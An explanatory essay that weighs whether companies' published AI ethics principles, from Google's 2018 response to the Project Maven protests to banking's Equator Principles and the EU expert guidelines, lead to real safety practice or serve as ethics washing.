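# Corporate AI Ethics Principles: First Step Towards Safety Practice or Substitute for It

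## What companies' AI principles say and what is in dispute

AI ethics principles are published statements, in general terms, of the values or limits that a company says will guide its work on artificial intelligence. Microsoft, IBM, Google, OpenAI and other firms began issuing them around 2016. They typically cover fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. Some companies add that they may revise their principles as they learn more.

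People disagree about whether companies' AI principles lead to safety practice or replace it. Some see them as a sensible first step in a field that nobody yet understands well, in which a company states its aims, learns what works, and builds tested safeguards from there. Others think the principles take the place of safeguards that outsiders could measure, and that companies rewrite them once keeping them becomes expensive. Critics call the worst cases ethics washing, meaning talk of ethics that makes a firm look responsible but doesn't match its practice. Google's principles of June 2018 are a good place to start because reporters covered the dispute that led to them almost week by week.

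### Project Maven and Google's principles of June 2018

In April 2017 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Bob Work, set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), told the team to start by automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, with software that detects objects, classifies them and raises alerts. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reported a talk by the team's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor. He said the software would start with 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon" and that the department could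 not build the system without commercial partners.

Google became one of those partners in September 2017. According to The Intercept (2018), the company tried to conceal the contract by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, but Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed it in March 2018. Google executives played it down as a $9 million job, but internally the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, which suggests how much revenue a company might give up by promising to stay out of such work.

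Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In the letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed, they asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military could easily use the software for those purposes once it was delivered. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April. By the start of June there were more than 4,000, according to *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), a Bloomberg report in Fortune. About a dozen people resigned.

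On Friday 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that new ethical principles would follow within a week, according to a Gizmodo story quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Pichai published the principles on 7 June. 9to5Google (2018) reported that he and other leaders, including founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had been working on them since the protest began.

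Google's decision to give up Maven is weak evidence that principles change what a company does. Google had not yet published any principles, though it may have been drafting them at the time, and Greene attributed the decision to the backlash.

Google introduced its seven aims as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It wrote that AI applications should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy by design, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the rest. It then listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

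- technologies that cause overall harm or are likely to
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone injure them
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose runs against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The first of these allows Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if Google itself judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The weapons item is closer to a flat refusal, but it is narrower than what the employees had asked for, and Google added that it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The wording leaves unclear whether the list would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage does not have injury as its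 principal purpose, though one could argue that it directly facilitates injury.

The preamble to Google's 2018 principles also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which covered the company's approach as a whole. A later copy, Google's *AI Principles*, adds directly beneath the four exclusions that "this list may evolve" as experience deepens. That made the exclusions explicitly provisional, and in February 2025 Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance, as a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025) records.

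### How many such documents there were, and what they had in common

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 sets of AI principles, ten of them from industry. The earliest of the ten is a list of rules that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published in 2016. IBM, DeepMind and the British software firm Sage published theirs in 2017. Google, OpenAI, SAP and Sony followed in 2018, when Microsoft and IBM each published a second text. The paper compared the documents by counting keywords and found that companies wrote a good deal about collaboration and rather little about privacy and security. These counts measure what the documents emphasize, not how the companies behave.

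The larger survey, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covered 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. It also included reports and discussion papers, so the difference between the smaller survey's 27 documents and these 84 is not a year's growth. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency came up in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

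Those numbers overstate the agreement. Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers differed on what each principle means, why it matters, whom it binds and how to carry it out. It also remained unclear which principle should take priority when two conflict, and who should enforce any of them. Their findings on transparency bear directly on the dispute over company principles, because the calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 21 guidelines and found that only four covered certification of AI products.

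### What it takes to break a promise

Under "Be built and tested for safety", Google said that it would apply "strong" safety practices, design its systems to be "appropriately cautious", and test them in constrained environments "in appropriate cases". If a critic found a product that nobody had tested in a constrained environment, Google could reply that the case was not an appropriate one, and nothing in the wording would disprove that.

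To see what is missing, suppose a company sells software that spots people in video from rescue aircraft, and starts with the same sentence about building and testing for safety.

To turn the principle into a commitment, meaning a published promise definite enough that someone could notice a breach, the company would first have to name a test. For example, it could promise to run each version of the software on a fixed set of video frames that the software has never seen, showing 1,000 people, some of them at night or under trees. It would then be clear what counts as running the test. But the company could run it, score badly and release the product anyway, so it would also have to publish a threshold with a consequence, such as not releasing any version that misses more than 20 of the 1,000 people.

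Suppose a version then misses 23 people, and the product manager argues that eight of them were almost invisible and should not count, which brings the number down to 15. If the manager with the launch date also decides whether to exclude those eight, the threshold will tend to move when it is needed most. The company therefore has to say who decides, and it helps if that person can stop a release without the product side overruling them.

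A company can still do all of this privately. Customers can see that the software was released, but they have only the company's word for the score. Someone has to check, and the check counts as independent verification only if the checker is outside the company's control and has enough access to find a breach, which here means access to the frames, the scores and the version that shipped.

A safeguard is the working measure itself, such as a test that engineers actually run or an official's power to stop a launch. A company may run excellent tests without mentioning them publicly, or publish a precise commitment without assigning anyone to carry it out. Outsiders could not tell from Google's 2018 wording whether its testing was good or poor. A precise commitment can also be lax, since a limit of 600 missed people is as easy to check as a limit of 20 but protects almost nobody.

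Developers of the most capable AI models now publish safety frameworks for severe dangers. A framework names levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the developer requires at each level. Like ethics principles, a framework is a set of commitments, so a developer can publish one without putting the safeguards in place.

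### First reactions to Google's text

The digital-rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) gave the friendliest early response, calling Google's principles "a good first step" and recommending that other companies consider similar ones. But it objected that Google had not committed to independent review, so the public would have to rely on secret internal processes. EFF also thought Google's phrase about widely accepted international law left open the hard question of how much of that law applies to AI, which states have not settled. It would have preferred Google to try to stay out of AI-assisted surveillance altogether.

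The Conversation's *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* also called the principles an important start, but asked who decides what "appropriate" human control is, and on what basis. It proposed human rights impact assessments, independent oversight, and a way for people harmed by a system to bring a claim. Its deeper objection, which more detail would not resolve, was to Google's proposal to weigh benefits against risks. On a human rights view, a company may not violate the rights of a few people because many others gain.

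Reporters questioned the wording of Google's principles. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Google had not said which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", or whose norms on surveillance it meant. He also cited CNBC's observation that the pledge to "work to limit" harmful applications was less explicit than Google's earlier guidelines. The company reportedly said it could not control every use of its technology. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how Google would be held to the principles.

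The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) gave the harshest verdict, saying the principles had "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". Its main complaint was that a company that took ethics seriously would have written the policy first and then judged the military contract by it. It called for a firm rule, such as refusing to develop AI for any customer that lacks clear ethical guidelines for using it, and expected that Google would one day link to the principles in an apology.

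Admirers and detractors noticed much the same gap. EFF treated the missing review as something Google could still add, while The Next Web took the vagueness as a sign of the text's purpose. Both readings fit the text, so rereading it won't settle which is right, but they lead to different expectations of what would happen next.

### What each view predicts

If principles are a first step, later versions should grow more specific, replacing phrases such as "appropriate cases" with named tests and thresholds. Practice should also change after publication, with the company turning down projects it would otherwise have accepted or adding tests it would otherwise have skipped. Outside checks should increase, as EFF asked, and the company should keep to its principles even when that means giving up something it wants. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argues for giving this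 last condition heavy weight, because a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, and principles remain "vacuous until tested". By that standard, Google's refusal to build weapons had no real test until the company wanted a contract that conflicted with it.

If principles are a substitute for safety practice, companies that adopt them should behave no better than comparable companies that do not. Companies should weaken their promises as keeping them becomes costly. Pressure from employees, the public or legislators for rules should also fall, because the problem appears to be being dealt with. Jobin and colleagues report that private-sector documents in particular stress building public trust in AI, while a few others raise a similar worry, that trust may reduce scrutiny of the companies that make it.

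The most useful of these predictions is about cost, because the two views expect opposite things there. But the test is harder to apply when principles are provisional. Google said from the outset that it would adapt as it learned, and a company can honestly learn that a limit was badly drawn. A company that is honestly learning should still be able to say what it learned, and some of its revisions should tighten the rules. If every revision loosens the rules after a limit has become expensive, learning is a poor explanation.

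It is hard to tell whether principles work by comparing companies that publish them with companies that don't. Careful companies may be more likely to publish, which would make the principles look effective when the companies were already careful. Companies in trouble may also be more likely to publish, as Google did during a staff revolt, and that would bias the comparison the other way. Measuring the effect would require knowing what the same company would have done had it published nothing, which nobody can observe directly. A fall in pressure for rules is also ambiguous, since it might mean that the principles made people complacent or that the problem got smaller.

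Principles may also have no effect. Employees, customers, rivals and courts may determine what a company does regardless of the principles it publishes, and the end of Maven fits that reading fairly well. This possibility makes substitution in particular hard to show, because a finding that companies with principles act like those without them would fit either explanation equally well. Showing substitution requires identifying what the principles displaced, such as a test the company dropped or a bill legislators shelved.

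The two main views are compatible, since the same principle can be a first step towards safety practice in one setting and a substitute for it in another. An engineer might cite the phrase "be built and tested for safety" to win an extra month of testing, while a legislator might read the same line and decide that a law on testing can wait. A study conducted inside the firm would detect the first effect but miss the second.

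## Why provisional principles might lead to prudent practice

The argument for starting with provisional principles, which a company says it may change as it learns, goes roughly as follows:

1. AI changes so fast that detailed rules written today will soon stop making sense.
2. A published statement, even a loose one, gives staff, customers and critics something to cite when the company falls short of it.
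3. The company can revise the statement as it gains experience, which makes it more exact.
4. So a provisional statement is a reasonable way to start.

The conclusion is modest because it rests mostly on comparing a provisional statement with saying nothing. A company could also publish two or three firm commitments immediately and leave the rest open, and nothing in the argument counts against this.

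### Which rules go out of date

A committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that some algorithms already diagnosed medical conditions more accurately than doctors but could not necessarily explain their decisions to that standard, so a hospital that followed the rule might have to give up a tool that saves lives. The conflict may also be temporary, since researchers were working on ways to make accurate systems explainable. A balance between accuracy and explanation fixed in 2019 would have been based on the methods available then.

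The worry about pace is justified for rules about methods but much weaker for rules about purposes. A company that refuses to build weapons does not need to reconsider when its software gets better at recognizing trucks. Whittlestone and colleagues themselves cite industry commitments not to develop technology for autonomous weapons as specific enough to guide action and hold people to account, though they add that such a rule matters to only one sector and that many people disagree with it.

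Rules about who decides also become outdated slowly. In the example of the rescue-aircraft software, a test set of 1,000 people would be outdated as soon as the aircraft carried better cameras. The new cameras would not affect the rule that the manager who has to meet the launch date may not decide which people to exclude from the count. The pace of AI development is therefore a good reason to keep test sets and thresholds open to revision, but not much of a reason to keep everything open.

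### Something to cite

The Maven protest showed that staff can put pressure on a company without a published text to cite. Since before AI companies had principles, organizational researchers have studied whether such a text makes the pressure stronger, mostly by looking at corporate social responsibility (CSR), the social and environmental duties that companies say they accept.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argued that a gap between what a company says about its responsibilities and what it does is not necessarily bad, because the gap can stimulate improvement. They call it aspirational talk when a company describes itself in ways that its current practice cannot yet match.

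The theory behind this comes from the philosopher John Austin, who observed that people do things by speaking. When a priest pronounces a couple married, the words make the marriage. A promise commits the speaker as soon as it is spoken, but what happens afterwards depends on other people. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, concentrate on that second stage. If a company announces that it will be carbon neutral by 2030, it is committed from that day, but the result depends on years of work by people who may have had no part in the announcement. During those years, audiences hold the company to its words, sometimes treating a vague statement with no explicit obligation as a promise. When the oil company BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", for example, critics responded with spoofs and put more pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuel. Managers expect such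 reactions and may act to narrow the gap between what the company says and what it does.

That example shows that BP came under pressure, but not that it changed what it did. Christensen and colleagues also explain why the talk may not lead to action. Managers often choose vague wording on purpose, so that they can deny an unwelcome interpretation later and each audience can hear what it wants to hear. People inside a company may tolerate a gap between words and actions for a while, especially in departments that find the ambition inspiring, but eventually some become impatient or disillusioned.

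Much of the support for aspirational talk is theoretical. Koep (2018), in *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*, described the earlier research on it as exclusively conceptual. She interviewed CSR professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US, one of whom called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*. The practitioners' views are useful, but people who write such statements for a living have some incentive to believe they work.

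Pressure from disappointed staff can also be less helpful. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning sustainability pioneer in the cosmetics industry, found that the company's high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, and that employees could come to see a failure to meet them as hypocrisy. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical paper, argues that staff may then disengage if managers keep repeating rhetoric that mainly persuades themselves, and that things go better when managers start talking in a way that leaves room for open disagreement.

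On a rival account, good words make conduct worse. Ethics Unwrapped describes experiments on moral credentialing, in which people who have shown, at least to themselves, that they are good then allow themselves more leeway. In one experiment, people who had bought "green" products afterwards cheated more than people who had bought ordinary ones. A company with a legal department and a board is very different from an individual buyer, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gap between words and conduct always leads to better conduct.

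### Creeping commitment among banks

The best-documented case of loose principles gaining force comes from banking. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing the environmental and social risks of the dams, mines and power plants that banks finance. In the early 2000s, campaign groups were attacking ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB over projects they financed, including logging and palm oil. Those four banks and six others launched the standard in June 2003. Joining was easy, and campaigners complained that it took little more than a press release. By May 2012 the standard had 77 adopters, and since 2006 it had nominally covered about 80% of cross-border project lending.

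Haack and colleagues interviewed 34 people, eight of them twice, and analysed more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years the banks talked mostly about how many of them had joined, while campaigners complained that members were not applying the principles. From about 2007 the banks increasingly took up their critics' themes and wrote about training, internal procedures and public reporting. The researchers call this moral entrapment, because a bank that has publicly accepted its critics' standard finds it embarrassing to ignore. They think the banks then gradually do more in practice, which they call creeping commitment.

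Their interviews suggest how this might work inside a bank. To apply the principles, the bank appoints specialists in environmental risk. They care about the subject, and their official role gives them some standing when they argue with colleagues who care mainly about profit. When they meet resistance, they turn to outside campaigners, who raise the same demands in public. One campaigner said the bank usually comes back after some years with a "very much watered down" version of what the campaigners had asked for. Representatives of banks that had refused to join repeatedly said the principles "may get out of control", which suggests they didn't see them as an empty gesture.

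Still, most of this is evidence about how people talked. Haack and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the criticism caused the banks to change their language, and that they have no direct evidence of change inside any individual bank. Their interviewees also described ways to avoid the principles. A bank could invent a sub-category such as B+ to keep a project out of the highest risk class, or restructure a loan as ordinary corporate finance so that the principles no longer applied. A bank that was getting better at both describing its procedures and avoiding them could have produced much the same documents.

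The study ends by recommending patience. It argues that strict entry rules might have limited the standard to a small group of banks, whereas easy entry brought in many banks that later came under pressure to meet it. Events in 2024 make that advice look less safe. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported for Reuters that JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were no longer signatories. Citi was one of the four banks whose critics had prompted the standard. All four departing banks said that the principles would continue to inform their work, so they may have kept their procedures, but they had left the group through which they had publicly committed to the standard.

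When six big US banks left another voluntary group, the Net Zero Banking Alliance, they said their own climate commitments were unaffected. GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* suggested that growing Republican hostility to such initiatives may have played a part in their departure. Moral entrapment works only while the people a company wants to please would be angry if it backed out. If powerful people start punishing companies for making a commitment, those companies come under pressure to abandon it.

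AI companies also differ from the banks in ways that probably weaken the mechanism. The banks shared one standard, so critics could compare them, and campaigners could see a dam or a mine and threaten the loan behind it. An AI company usually writes its own principles, and much of what they cover happens inside the company. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) searched the web for what 24 AI companies had done about their principles and concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, particularly by building software tools and releasing them openly. Practice at these companies did catch up somewhat, but they are a small minority, and companies of that size might have built the tools anyway.

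### Whether revision makes principles more exact

Whittlestone and colleagues regard principles as important but only a starting point, and their paper gives the best account of how a company could learn to make general principles precise. They see three obstacles: principles are often too broad to guide anyone, different groups interpret the same word differently, and principles conflict when applied to real cases. For instance, when Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London on software to detect acute kidney injury early, protecting patients' records conflicted with using them to improve diagnosis. "Respect privacy" and "benefit society" are both good principles, but a hospital can't decide which records to share from them alone.

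They propose collecting such conflicts, working out how to resolve them in particular cases, and using the results to write better standards and regulation. After several hospital projects, a company could replace "respect privacy" with a rule on which records it will accept and what patients must be told. The argument for provisional principles depends on experience making them more exact in this way. Outsiders would benefit too, provided someone independent could check whether the company follows the rule.

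Principles might do some good even if they stay vague. Medical students learn to do no harm, although the phrase settles few difficult cases. Doctors once tended to assume they knew best, and the principle of respecting patients' autonomy helped change that. A doctor who believes in the principle will make sure a patient understands the treatment, while one who doesn't may just get a consent form signed. AI developers who had absorbed similar principles might follow later rules more willingly and use better judgment where the rules run out. This is a reasonable argument for having principles alongside outside rules, but the comparison makes AI look more like medicine than it is. As de Laat notes, the young AI community lacks medicine's common values, professional norms and mechanisms of accountability.

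None of this shows that companies will use revision to make their principles more exact. Managers' reasons for choosing vague language don't disappear with experience. Revision can also be slow. When the Equator banks produced a draft of the third version of their principles, the director of BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors the banks, complained that it had taken seven years since the second and might still not be the commitment that was needed. BankTrack could be expected to criticize the banks, but seven years would be a very long time in AI.

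### Permission to revise works in both directions

The main objection to provisional principles is that the clause that lets a company correct mistakes also lets it drop limits that have become expensive. Its managers may sincerely conclude that a limit was too broad, and they will find that conclusion easier to reach when the limit is losing them a large contract.

The wording of a promise can affect whether a company keeps it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has promised not to sell its software to a certain kind of customer, and that keeping the promise would cost it 100 in lost business. Being seen to break a firm promise would cost it 150 in resignations, lost customers and bad press, so it would keep its word. But if the promise was provisional, the company could announce a revision at a cost of only 40, which would leave it 60 better off than keeping the promise.

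With these figures, whatever the wording, the company keeps its promise if doing so costs less than 40 and abandons it if doing so costs more than 150. Between 40 and 150, it keeps only a firm promise. Unfortunately, a promise is most useful in this range, because a company will do what is cheap with little commitment.

A defender can reply that the company might never have made the firm promise. Suppose that when the company publishes, it doesn't know whether keeping the promise will cost 20 or 100, and thinks both equally likely. It would keep a firm promise in either case, at an average cost of 60. It would keep a provisional promise if that cost 20, but revise it, at a cost of 40, if keeping it cost 100, so the average cost would be 30. If publishing either version earns 50 in goodwill, the company can expect to lose 10 on the firm promise and gain 20 on the provisional one. It therefore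 publishes the provisional one, and the public gets a promise with an even chance of being kept instead of no promise.

This reply holds only if the goodwill is low. If either version earns 70 in goodwill, the company would gain 10 from a firm promise, so it would be willing to make one. But it would gain 40 from a provisional promise, so it makes that one instead, and the public loses a firm promise that the company would have kept. The company would choose the firm version only if people gave it noticeably more credit than the provisional one. If the provisional promise earned only 35, for example, the company would gain 5 from it, less than the 10 from the firm one.

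Much therefore depends on whether people notice the difference between "we will not" and "we will not, for now". Christensen and colleagues point out that audiences may hear promises in vague statements, which suggests that people often miss the difference. This supports the objection, because a company can then get nearly full credit for a weak promise. But it also supports the defence, because people who thought they had a real promise will be angrier when the company revises it, which raises the penalty for revising above 40. Which effect is larger probably varies by company.

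### Conditions for prudent revision

A company can decide how it will change its principles, even though it can't do much about how carefully people read them. A sensible procedure would make it harder to drop a limit because it has become expensive, but still let the company correct a limit that was badly drawn.

Giving notice is the simplest part. The company should announce a looser rule some weeks before it takes effect, and before signing a contract or releasing a product that the old rule would have excluded. Employees and customers can then object before the company acts on the change. A tighter rule can take effect immediately.

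The company should also give reasons that identify what it learned. Suppose the rescue-software company raises its limit from 20 missed people in 1,000 to 30. It might explain that its new test set contains far more night-time images, and that a version that missed 18 people on the old set misses 27 on the new one. An outsider with access to both sets could check that explanation, but not a claim that "the field has evolved". If the real reason is that a rival with no such limit is winning customers, the company should say so, so that readers know the change reflects competition rather than new evidence about safety.

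Companies should keep old versions of their principles public, with dates, so that anyone can compare them. Otherwise a new employee sees only the current text and can't tell whether it used to be stricter. Google's 2018 promise to adapt as it learned included no such commitment.

Finally, loosening a rule should be harder than tightening it. The head of safety might be able to tighten a rule alone, while loosening it would require a board vote and a published opinion from an outside reviewer. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a company that replaces "no more than 20 missed in 1,000" with "industry-leading accuracy" may present the change as an improvement. It would be safer to treat a change as loosening if it permits something the old text prohibited or makes a breach harder to notice.

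Making a limit harder to loosen may also make a company hesitate to adopt it. Members of a voluntary group can also leave. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reported that four major US banks left the Equator Principles after the group changed its governance and its rules for signatories, though the timing doesn't prove that the changes caused them to leave. A company unsure about a stricter limit could adopt it for a trial year and say in advance that it will lapse unless renewed, which would at least make clear how long the promise lasts.

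If these conditions raised the cost of loosening from 40 to 110 in the invented example, the company would keep a promise that cost it 100 but could still give up one that cost it 130. The conditions don't work if the company can quietly revise them too, so the procedure for making changes has to be a firm commitment even when the principles are provisional. The pace of AI doesn't justify leaving the procedure open, because a company can give notice of changes and keep old versions of its principles online however quickly its models improve.

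## Why published principles might take the place of safeguards

The charge of ethics washing is about as old as most of the principles it targets. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, an internet law scholar, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, nine days before Google published its principles.

Critics who call published principles a substitute for safeguards may mean that the principles take the place of safeguards within a company, that they reduce public demand for rules, or that they delay or weaken laws. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a company might ignore its principles while legislators still pass a strict law.

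### Inside the company

Long before AI companies published principles, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. Having the policy earns support, but following it closely might get in the way of the work, so the organization keeps the policy and lets the work carry on separately. This separation, called decoupling, can last for years because people assume their colleagues are acting in good faith and managers avoid inspecting too closely.

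Published principles can take the place of safeguards without anyone lying. The rescue-software company, for example, might publish a sentence about testing for safety because its customers expect one. The sales staff assume the engineers are testing, while the engineers assume the sentence is there for the customers. Nobody asks for a test score because the answer might delay the launch.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described another form, in which an organization carries out its policy but the policy has little to do with its intended result. They thought this form was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more evidence that organizations follow their policies. For example, the rescue-software company might run its test before every release, using only images taken in clear weather, and meet its limit each time. This would satisfy an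 auditor who asked whether the company tests its software, but the software would still miss people in fog.

Decoupling doesn't imply substitution, though, because an empty promise may not displace any safeguard. Principles might displace a safeguard if a manager decides that ethics training will do instead of a test team, or if customers who would have demanded test results accept the published statement instead. The second seems more plausible because it doesn't require anyone inside the company to mistake a statement for a test.

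Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, made the best-known argument that principles will do little by themselves. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, he observed that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and identified four things that make such principles work in medicine but are missing from AI development.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, at least at some basic level, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that develops AI, by contrast, owes its main fiduciary duties to its shareholders. The people its software affects may not even be its customers, as when a court buys a system that helps decide sentences.

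Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients, but the code is now highly detailed. Some of the biggest advances in medical ethics followed failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 responded to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 to abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines, have no comparable shared record of what good conduct requires, and may never learn how their decisions affected people.

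Principles also need methods that turn them into daily practice. Doctors usually follow hospital policies, ethics committees' decisions and precedents from similar cases, which others have tested and revised, rather than reasoning directly from "do no harm". Researchers have proposed methods for building values into software but have mostly tried them in universities. These methods can bring the right people and questions into the design process, but it is hard to use them to show how far the finished product reflects the values discussed.

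Finally, doctors are legally and professionally accountable. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise. Professional bodies in computing can expel a member, but in most countries a software engineer needs no licence, so the expelled member can keep working.

Mittelstadt makes a strong case that AI companies can't expect to get medicine's results by adopting its principles. But most of his argument concerns why principles might have no effect, not why they might replace a safeguard. His history also gives defenders of principles some reason for hope, since medicine's first codes were crude too. But a century passed between the 1847 code and the Nuremberg Code, and much of the improvement came after people had been badly hurt.

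Principles can also help to create safeguards. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that, in the absence of formal standards, a company's auditors should audit its products against its declared principles. They would list the ways in which a product could fail each principle and check for those failures before release. The auditors would still work for the company, however, and the process would work only if a bad result could stop the release. Similarly, Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organization embedded them in its culture and enforced them.

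To refute the claim that principles replace safeguards inside companies, a researcher would need the companies' internal records. The claim would be wrong about any company that kept or expanded its testing after publishing principles and whose customers kept asking for results. A cut in testing would not prove the claim, since budgets shrink for many reasons. Stronger evidence would be a memo cancelling a test on the grounds that the principles, or the committee that oversees them, already cover the matter.

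### Public demand for rules

Principles might also reassure people who would otherwise press for rules. The economist Thomas Lyon described this effect in the chemical industry in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). After a leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's American trade association found that the public trusted chemical companies about as much as tobacco companies and nuclear power. It created a programme called Responsible Care and required members to follow its codes of practice. Lyon wrote that when a whole industry regulates itself, it can convince politicians and the public that the most urgent problems have been solved and that their effort is better spent elsewhere.

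Problems arise when people relax more than the improvement in safety justifies. This happens more easily with AI principles than with chemical leaks, because outsiders can measure a leak.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that technology companies use universities, as well as their own statements, to create an illusion of action and so stall regulation. Times Higher Education reported his warning to university leaders that big firms were funding academic work on AI ethics for this purpose.

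Rodrigo Ochigame made this charge as an insider in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, under its director, Joichi Ito, and concluded that talk of "ethical AI" was aligned with a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable limits on controversial technologies. The article describes a $27 million MIT-Harvard fund for AI ethics, whose first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Ito and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, according to Ochigame, discussed in a private meeting how promoting AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both said their original intentions had been nobler.

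This testimony is useful because executives seldom say such things in public, but it comes from one disillusioned participant, and neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to the magazine. The fund's sources of money also support the story less than the article's title suggests. The Knight Foundation (2022) lists the backers as itself, the Hewlett Foundation, Reid Hoffman and Luminate, an organization founded by The Omidyar Group. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, so some of the money came from technology fortunes, but none of the big AI companies is on the list.

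Ochigame's own chronology fits poorly with the idea that principles calm the people who care most about AI. Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM all announced principles or fairness tools in 2018. In the same year thousands of technology workers protested against their employers' contracts with the military, the police and immigration authorities, and in 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned facial recognition.

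Still, organized activists may be the hardest people to reassure. Principles could have more effect on people who are mildly worried and want a reason to stop thinking about it, and the protests might have been larger without them. Experiments can test this more directly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek strict regulation. The claim about AI principles would be seriously weakened if similar experiments, using companies' actual texts, repeatedly found that readers wanted regulation just as much afterwards.

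### Delaying law, or shaping it

Wagner was mainly worried about policymakers. They agreed that something must be done about technology but not on what, and ethics offered them an easy option. In his view, "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. His main example was the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission didn't simply call for those rights to be implemented. When officials turn a right into an ethical recommendation, a person whose right is violated can't go to court to enforce the recommendation.

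He also pointed out that the Commission had created an odd incentive by hinting at stricter rules without saying when it would introduce them. Companies would have to violate the voluntary guidelines often, and very publicly, before anyone made them binding.

The Commission asked a group of 52 experts, including Metzinger, to write the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members for *No red lines* and counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Counting lobby associations, industry had 26 seats, half the total. Four members were ethics experts, and ten organizations in the group worked on consumer protection and civil rights.

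Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been asked to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and refers to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organization BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure that "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

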